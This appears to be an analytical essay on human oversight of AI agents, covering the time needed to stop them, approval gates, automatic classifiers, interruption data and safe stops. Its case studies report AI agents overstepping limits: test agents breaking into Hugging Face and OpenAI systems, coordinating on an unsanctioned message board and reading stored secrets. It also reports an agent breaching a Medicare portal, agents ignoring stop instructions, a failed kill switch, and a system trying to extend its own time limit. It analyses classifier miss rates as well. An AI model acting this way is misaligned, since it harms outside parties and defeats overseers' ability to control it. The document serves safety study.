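This delay is part of the time needed. In the invented database episode, the engineer acted alone, and the session closed four minutes after the alert. Suppose instead that only the head of operations may revoke a production password. The engineer understands the problem at 14:08 and reaches him at 14:15. The head of operations spends ten minutes finding out which customers would lose service, then revokes the password at 14:25, and the session closes half a minute later. The time needed has risen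 from 4 minutes to 19.5, and 17.5 of those minutes come after the engineer has understood the problem.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack.

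OpenAI's staff had several warnings. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The lead time for each warning is the time between it and 04:38 UTC on July 11, when the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server.

| Warning | What staff did | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Testing and training continued | About 45 days |
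| June 27: a security tool flagged agents probing the research network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that stopping was not required | 13 to 14 days |
| July 5: after an internal service failed, an alert led responders to signs that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 | 5 days 9 hours |
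| July 19, 12:03 UTC: the security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 and had blocked all new runs by July 20 | 8 days 7 hours too late |

The first three lead times were far longer than any response time in the earlier sections. Nobody at OpenAI needed to read or think faster to prevent the intrusion, which ran until July 13.

The July 19 alert came too late to protect Hugging Face, but by then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, where some harm could still be prevented. At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Responders began stopping the runs almost three hours later, three minutes after an agent had finished its assigned task.

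OpenAI gives no reason for the five-and-a-half-hour delay. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also came on weekends.

OpenAI then took another day to connect its own incident with Hugging Face's, although the two companies were already in contact and each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. They learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounting a conference talk by OpenAI).

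### What the responders could have known

Warnings look clearer to someone who knows what happened next. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who didn't know did, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. To be fair, we have to judge each decision at OpenAI by what staff knew, or could easily have checked, when they made it.

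The first signs came in May, when a team saw agents reach the internet against the rules. The team could not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but a company can decide to stop a run for breaking the rules alone, without predicting what the agents will do next. The team may have had neither the authority to stop the run nor a clear place to report what they saw.

On June 27 the on-call staff had a plausible innocent explanation for the intrusion alarms, because a test that asks agents to break into software will set them off, much as an administrator's scan does on a company network. But the responders had also found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network, which was not part of the test. The evening before, agents had created two administrator accounts on that service. Anyone who listed its users would have seen them, but OpenAI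 doesn't say whether anyone checked.

The alert alone might not have justified a stop, but the investigation's findings probably did. Tracing the activity to ExploitGym settled whether an outsider had broken in, which is what a security team usually asks, but didn't explain why the agents were doing something the test didn't require. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

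The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to judge. Responders had rebuilt the service within about five and a half hours of opening the incident and had closed the flaw they knew about. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which suggested the repair had worked. The agents were back on the public internet just after midnight on July 8, and soon afterwards they exploited another flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

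Responders couldn't have known about that flaw, but they did know that agents had already found a previously unknown flaw in the same software. The repair did nothing to change how the agents behaved. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or its significance, although the responders of June 27 had identified it.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The right fix depends on that reasoning. If the on-call staff misread the evidence on June 27, they needed better information or specialist help. If they saw the danger but lacked the authority to stop the run, or expected trouble for stopping it, more information would not have helped. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals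 "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Alerts at Hugging Face over a weekend

Hugging Face also had signals that did not reach a person in time. It later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to 13, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The earliest came before the breach of its own servers. About 44% of the actions fell on Saturday July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face's systems did not raise their severity as they should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the software connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team.

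About 11.5 hours passed between the first loss of internal data on Saturday and the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server. Within another 13 hours they had administrative control of several groups of servers. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. A team that reviewed its alerts on Monday morning would have been a day too late to stop the agents from gaining that control.

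Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This removes most of the delay in passing an alert on, but it doesn't shorten the time the responder takes to recognise the danger or get permission to take a service offline.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since set a time limit on the decision to stop. It is expanding the use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

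The new rule requires staff to have a reason to continue, whereas on June 27 they continued because they saw no need to stop. If the rule had applied on July 19, and the notification and decision had each taken 30 minutes, staff would have paused the runs by 13:03, 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This is only an illustration, because the July 19 alert came from a different kind of monitor and OpenAI might have needed longer to make a pause take effect.

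The rule might not have changed the decision of June 27. Responders had found the source of that alert, so the rule's effect would depend on whether knowing which test caused an alert makes it false. An alert can be true even when its cause is known. OpenAI plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to cross a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and to decide who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Such a list would have covered June 27 more clearly than the time limit does.

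Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. That lead is useful, but OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying this incident, and a replay of one attack doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise in a normal month. The June 27 alert also came about ten times as far ahead of the breach as the replay alert, but the run continued.

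A real incident followed in September, when a model reached the live internet during training. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Those 18 minutes don't include the time taken to decide what to do.

An agent may keep running even after an operator decides to stop it. David Robinson, who left OpenAI after working on safety transparency, describes a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026).

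### The Medicare portal

Warnings between organisations can take even longer. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent saw internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, but no individual's data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

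Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems did not detect the access, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates of what followed.

| Step, in Australian time | Time since the previous step |
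|---|---|
| June 19: the agent enters the portal | – |
| By August 12: OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 days |
| September 10, 02:42: OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| September 11, 14:12: the agency's security team sees the email | 35.5 hours |
| September 15: the team confirms the flaw | 4 days |
| About September 19: the Prime Minister's office and national cyber-security officials learn of it | 4 days |

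OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of past runs, so some delay before August 12 is understandable. It explained the gap before the email as time for "validating and investigating the facts". The 29 days are harder to justify that way, because Services Australia could inspect its own portal and confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email. A provisional warning in August would have let the two organisations investigate at the same time.

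The reporting channel added to the delay. OpenAI emailed the agency's address for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day. The email arrived early on a Thursday, but nobody saw it until Friday afternoon, so initial validation did not begin until after the weekend. A phone call to the agency's security operations centre, which has staff at all hours, would probably have saved several days.

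A notice in September could not have prevented the access in June. However, the portal had a flaw that other intruders could have used, and 88 days passed between the agent finding it and the agency confirming it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Organisational delay can be just as damaging when an incident lasts less than an hour. One example is the failure at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on August 1, 2012, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in a 2013 order against the firm. The failure involved ordinary software rather than AI.

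Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old, faulty function. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, the first of them 89 minutes before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending unwanted orders. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which triggered the old function on those as well.

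According to the Commission, Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident. A rule to disconnect from the market after five minutes of unexplained trading would have limited the loss to about $50 million, if losses grew evenly over time. That assumption is rough, but the argument for such a rule doesn't depend on the exact figure. Staff can disconnect before they understand the fault, whereas trying to repair it without understanding it may make matters worse.

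The two companies' early warnings failed at different stages. Knight's staff never read the emails, so a proper alarm might have been enough to prevent the loss. OpenAI's staff read and investigated the June 27 alert, so a more noticeable one would not have helped.

### Rapid-response teams in hospitals

Many hospitals have tried to solve the problem of authority with a rapid-response team of clinicians trained in intensive care. Any member of the ward staff may call the team when a patient meets set criteria, such as a very fast heartbeat or very slow breathing, without first persuading a senior doctor that the patient is in danger.

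The largest early test was the MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System* (Hillman et al., 2005). The trial randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team, while the other 11 carried on as before. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with a team, compared with 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 in the hospitals with a team and 5.86 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

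One possible reason is that staff often didn't call the team. They called for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. The trial tested the teams as hospitals used them, so it doesn't show whether a prompt call for every such patient would have saved lives. Both groups of hospitals also improved during the trial, which made a difference between them harder to detect.

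*What Stops Hospital Clinical Staff from Following Protocols?* (Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) later examined why staff don't call. In a survey of patients across an Australian health service, about four in ten of those who met the criteria had not received the required response, although most of the staff involved had recognised that the criteria applied and were worried about the patient. They gave mainly social and cultural reasons. A nurse may hesitate to call in outsiders when her colleagues think they can manage, or may fear criticism if the patient turns out to be well.

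This problem differs from alarm fatigue because these staff noticed the signs and took them seriously. At an AI company, a written rule that anyone may stop a run will have little effect if the first person to use it has to spend the next day defending the decision.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

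As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

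The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose qualified overseers with authority and to support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for noticing a problem, deciding what to do or stopping the system. The Act sets deadlines only for a later step, reporting serious incidents to the authorities, which is usually due within 15 days of the maker becoming aware of the incident, or 2 days for the most disruptive kinds. A single limit in minutes would make little sense for systems as different as a hiring tool and a machine controller. But without a limit, a company could install a stop button, require three signatures before anyone presses it, and claim to comply. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the damage is done before the third signature, and the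 wording supports that argument but doesn't guarantee that it would succeed.

An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover most coding agents, because ordinary programming is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it would probably not have applied to OpenAI's ExploitGym runs.

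### Authority, resources and the cost of needless stops

Passi and Singh argue that a company should make people responsible for oversight only if it also gives them the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. They say a person needs to understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to control it before they can intervene in time. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They warn that without these conditions, overseers become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others caused.

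The events at OpenAI partly support the argument. The on-call staff had technical evidence on June 27 but may have lacked the specialist knowledge to see what it implied about the agents. The rapid-response research complicates the argument, because the nurses had formal authority and often the right knowledge but still held back.

However, people with more authority to stop an agent may do so too often. A needless stop wastes computing and staff time and may interrupt work that others depend on. The earlier test for whether an alert is worth investigating also works for stopping if the burden of investigating is replaced with the burden of stopping, including any harm the stop does.

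Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and, if the alert is real, prevents a breach that would cost $2 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real is above 1%. If a company gets 100 such alerts a year and two are real, pausing for all of them costs $2 million and avoids $4 million in losses. If only one alert in 200 is real, the same pauses avoid an average of $1 million. In that case the critics are right, and the company would do better to improve its detector than to tell staff to pause more readily.

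Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how long it lasts. If staff can clear most alerts in half an hour and the pause costs $1,000, pausing is worthwhile even when the chance of harm is only 1 in 2,000. This supports OpenAI's approach of pausing first and then investigating, at least for work that can safely wait.

An engineer deciding whether to pause a run may weigh the risks very differently from her company. She will be criticised for a needless pause, but nobody may ever notice a breach she prevented. She may therefore wait until she is, say, 20% sure of a breach, even though the company would want her to act at 1%. The company can narrow that gap by stating the threshold in advance and taking responsibility for any stop that meets it, even if it proves needless.

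Stopping late can also disrupt work. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. A month later it was still pausing some other work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Halting one evaluation in June would almost certainly have been less disruptive. But one incident can't show how readily companies should stop, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff dismissed without harm resulting. A log of every decision to continue after a serious alert, with the time, reason and outcome, would supply that number. It would also record what people knew before they learned the outcome.

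## Approval, interruption, automatic pauses and undo

In the examples so far, operators and their organisations had to act before a harm deadline they couldn't move. Companies can also build agents so that the deadline comes later, or so that software stops the agent first and a person investigates afterwards.

In the invented database episode, the alert came at 14:06, the agent deleted the orders table at 14:09, and the engineer closed the session at 14:10. The comparison table shows how four ways of stopping an agent would have worked in this episode.

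| Method | Lead time | Time needed | Result in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate: the agent asks before acting | Lasts until somebody answers | Reading the request and deciding | The delete command waits until the engineer refuses it |
| Interruption: a person stops the running agent | Unchanged | Noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping | She is one minute late |
| Automatic pause: software stops the agent | Unchanged, but only the software has to meet the deadline | Seconds, with the diagnosis left for later | The session closes at about 14:06:30 |
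| Delay, staging or undo: the harm becomes final later | Longer by the delay, or by the time the company keeps deleted data | Includes restoring the data | If the company keeps deleted tables for seven days, she has a week |

### Approval gates

With an approval gate, a slow answer delays work instead of causing data loss, and the delay grows with the number of agents. In the earlier queueing example, 50 agents that had to wait for one operator were idle 40% of the time.

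An approval request has to come before the action that could cause harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request sent after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". The request also has to show the details the person needs to check, since someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in a later command.

An agent may ignore an instruction to ask first, just as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Enforcing approval requires software outside the agent that holds the command until a person approves it.

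Even a real approval gate fails if people approve every request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they read some requests. However, they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

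Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

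The testers had no data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline. But 17% is low even for the start of a session.

People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

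| How participants gave permission | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Set their own rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

In the second group, participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Better detection could not have lowered this rate, because the model had already passed all seven actions to them. In the third group, participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time.

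The comparison has weaknesses. Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants may also have welcomed some unrequested actions, since 88% of those who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

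The gap between roughly 14% in Anthropic's test and 60% in Yan's experiment may come partly from how often requests deserved refusal. More than a third did in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among requests that were presumably almost all harmless. Anthropic's testers therefore had the same reason to stop checking as a nurse whose alarms are 99% false.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

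A gate should therefore require approval only rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need approval about four times if only irreversible actions required it. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request, so reviewing all 500 actions would take over an hour, while a person could spend several minutes on each of the four. But software would have to recognise the irreversible actions before they ran. Anthropic's estimate also relies on classifications by its own model, which had limited knowledge of the systems involved.

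### Automatic reviewers

Companies have also given the approval decision to a second model. Claude Code's "auto mode" lets some actions through without review, including file reads and edits to project files, which version control can reverse. A classifier model allows or blocks most other actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

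The classifier works in two steps. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines only the actions the first flags. In the March results, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

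The invented episode began when the agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials, which is one of the behaviours the classifier is meant to block. If the classifier had worked, it would have stopped the agent at 14:00, six minutes before the alert.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way. A false alarm then leads to a retry instead of interrupting a person, so a high share of false alarms does less harm than it would on a hospital ward. If 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of those and 40 harmless actions, so only about 17% of its blocks would be justified. An engineer who received all 48 as alerts might soon stop reading them.

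Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, now has a similar reviewer. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. They don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

In the August test, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the commands the classifier allowed and approved the other 110. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

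Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14. In a comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain some of the gap.

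All these results come from the company that sells the product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants independent confirmation. In a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, many of them because they were file edits inside the project. Nobody knows how common such ambiguous cases are in ordinary work.

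If a company's agents attempt 20 dangerous commands in a year, an 11% miss rate would let about two through on average. If the misses are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets through. Reviewers like the testers would let about 17 through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the interruption data show

Anthropic's February study is the largest published source on how people stop running agents. It measured "turns" in Claude Code, from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and it has since fallen slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, so users' growing trust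 and more ambitious tasks probably contributed to it.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Only someone already watching can realistically interrupt a typical turn. In the earlier lognormal example, where the median response took four minutes, about 2% of responses would take less than 45 seconds. A 45-minute turn leaves more time to step in, but the agent can also build on a mistake for longer.

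Anthropic's model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Smaller shares came from users who had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Some corrections may have prevented serious harm, but the categories don't separate those from minor corrections, such as changing a variable name.

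The study covers one company's models, and most of the evidence on interruptions comes from programming. Anthropic's own model made the classifications, and privacy rules kept researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. The study did not measure whether interruptions came before the harm they were meant to prevent, or how many harms occurred without anyone interrupting.

### Skilled supervision or misplaced trust

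Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Inside the company, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People who approve every action catch few dangerous ones, so they may lose little protection by giving up that habit. Users also correct agents often. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and corrects the agent's work in detail.

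The same figures could also mean that users gradually stop checking and interrupt only when something looks wrong. According to Anthropic's August post, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that several of the software practitioners interviewed do not always read an agent's reasoning closely, because reading it takes too long or there is too much of it.

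*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice errors that don't look wrong. Each of 36 participants did six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the provided checks didn't detect, and participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

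Participants had usually tried to check the code, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

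In a study of 36 people, those with more experience using AI agents did not find more defects, but those with more skill in the programming language did. Beginners in the language fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from experience with agents, but it does not support the idea that using agents often makes someone good at checking them.

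A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

The study also gives a rough idea of how long a proper check takes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. These times cover the whole task, including instructing the agent, and each task involved a single function, but they are still many times longer than the median turn.

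Better displays may help operators find an agent's errors faster without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people working with an agent that browses the web. In the first, people and agent together got the cost of aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. A redesigned display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident than with the old display.

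Both accounts may be true of the same person. An experienced user can quickly stop an agent that is stuck in a loop and still miss a wrong total that looks plausible. Current evidence suggests that experienced users step in more often, but it doesn't show that they prevent more harm.

Interruption rates alone can't settle the question because they don't measure how often the agent went wrong. Suppose experienced users give agents harder work, so that 20% of their turns contain a serious error, compared with 6% for new users. Even if every interruption were justified, experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, would catch at most 45% of their turns with serious errors, while new users, who interrupt 5%, could catch up to 83% of theirs. The experienced group also includes only people who kept using the product, so it leaves out cautious users who gave up after a few sessions.

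To tell whether people interrupt agents in time, researchers would need to record when the first sign of trouble was visible, when the person interrupted and when each harm became irreversible. They would also need to count harms that nobody interrupted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions that record users' messages and agents' actions. Similar records could show how many actions pass between an error and its correction, but not whether the user was looking at the screen. Developers who publish their sessions may also be unusually careful.

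An experiment could separate the effect of experience from that of task choice by showing new and experienced users the same recorded runs. Anthropic's interpretation would gain support if experienced users stopped a larger share of serious errors before the irreversible step, without stopping many more runs that were going well. Such experiments should use realistic work, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises existing controlled studies for relying mostly on artificial tasks.

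### Agents that stop to ask

Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. If an agent asks before it acts, the operator has unlimited time to respond.

Most of these questions were about the work rather than safety. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and asked for approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

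An agent can ask only about doubts it is aware of. In the earlier budget experiment, models that went on to fail were still predicting success after using more than half of their budget. An agent that considers using a spare password a sensible solution has no reason to ask about it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) therefore tests whether separate monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as an assumption made to fill a gap in the instructions.

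### Circuit breakers and safe stops

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall fast. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

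Stock market "circuit breakers" pause trading for 15 minutes when prices fall 7%, whatever the cause. Traders can use that time to find out what has happened and check their orders. The pause can't undo the first 7%, so it limits a gradual loss but doesn't prevent a sudden one.

Claude Code has a similar limit. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user decides what to do. If there is no user to ask, the program ends. This limit is practical because the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions. Its false-alarm rate is 0.4%, so it would block about four of every thousand harmless actions it reviews. The fast check alone has a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, so an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions.

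A count of blocked actions would not have helped PocketOS if the classifier had allowed the single call that deleted the database. To prevent that kind of damage, the agent has to be stopped before its first harmful action.

Badly chosen limits can worsen the problem they are meant to contain. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour. Critics argued that the small gap between the limits encouraged investors to sell quickly before the market closed, and regulators suspended the rule that week. An agent might also respond to a limit it can see, as Sakana AI's research system did when it tried to extend its own time limit. The agent should therefore be unable to change the limit.

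Automated cars are a good model for how other autonomous agents should stop. If the driver doesn't respond to an alert, the car makes a stop that engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, the car keeps steering and switches on its hazard lights while it brakes. Switching off the automation instead would leave a moving car with nobody in control.

An agent's fallback must similarly be a state that is safe to stay in. A coding agent might finish or reverse its current database transaction, give up its write access, save its history and then wait. The Singapore Consensus describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, that requires active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email, much as a car checks that the driver is paying attention.

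### Why the first stop should be automatic

Stopping an agent requires less knowledge than finding out what went wrong. Software can detect an unexplained production session and close it. To decide whether the session was legitimate, the engineer has to know who authorised it and why the agent needed it.

If the engineer has to diagnose the problem before anyone stops the agent, her diagnosis uses up the lead time. With a three-minute lead time and the lognormal response times above, 64% of interventions come too late. If the same alert triggers a pause that takes half a minute, the pause prevents every harm the monitor detects three minutes ahead, assuming it works. The engineer can then investigate for an hour without losing the table. Human-factors evidence also supports pausing first, because people diagnose poorly under time pressure. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems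 to cover the first half-hour for a similar reason.

The argument holds only when the monitor detects the harm and stopping is safer than continuing. People must also still decide whether to restart a paused agent, and an operator who restarts every one without looking would again be approving out of habit.

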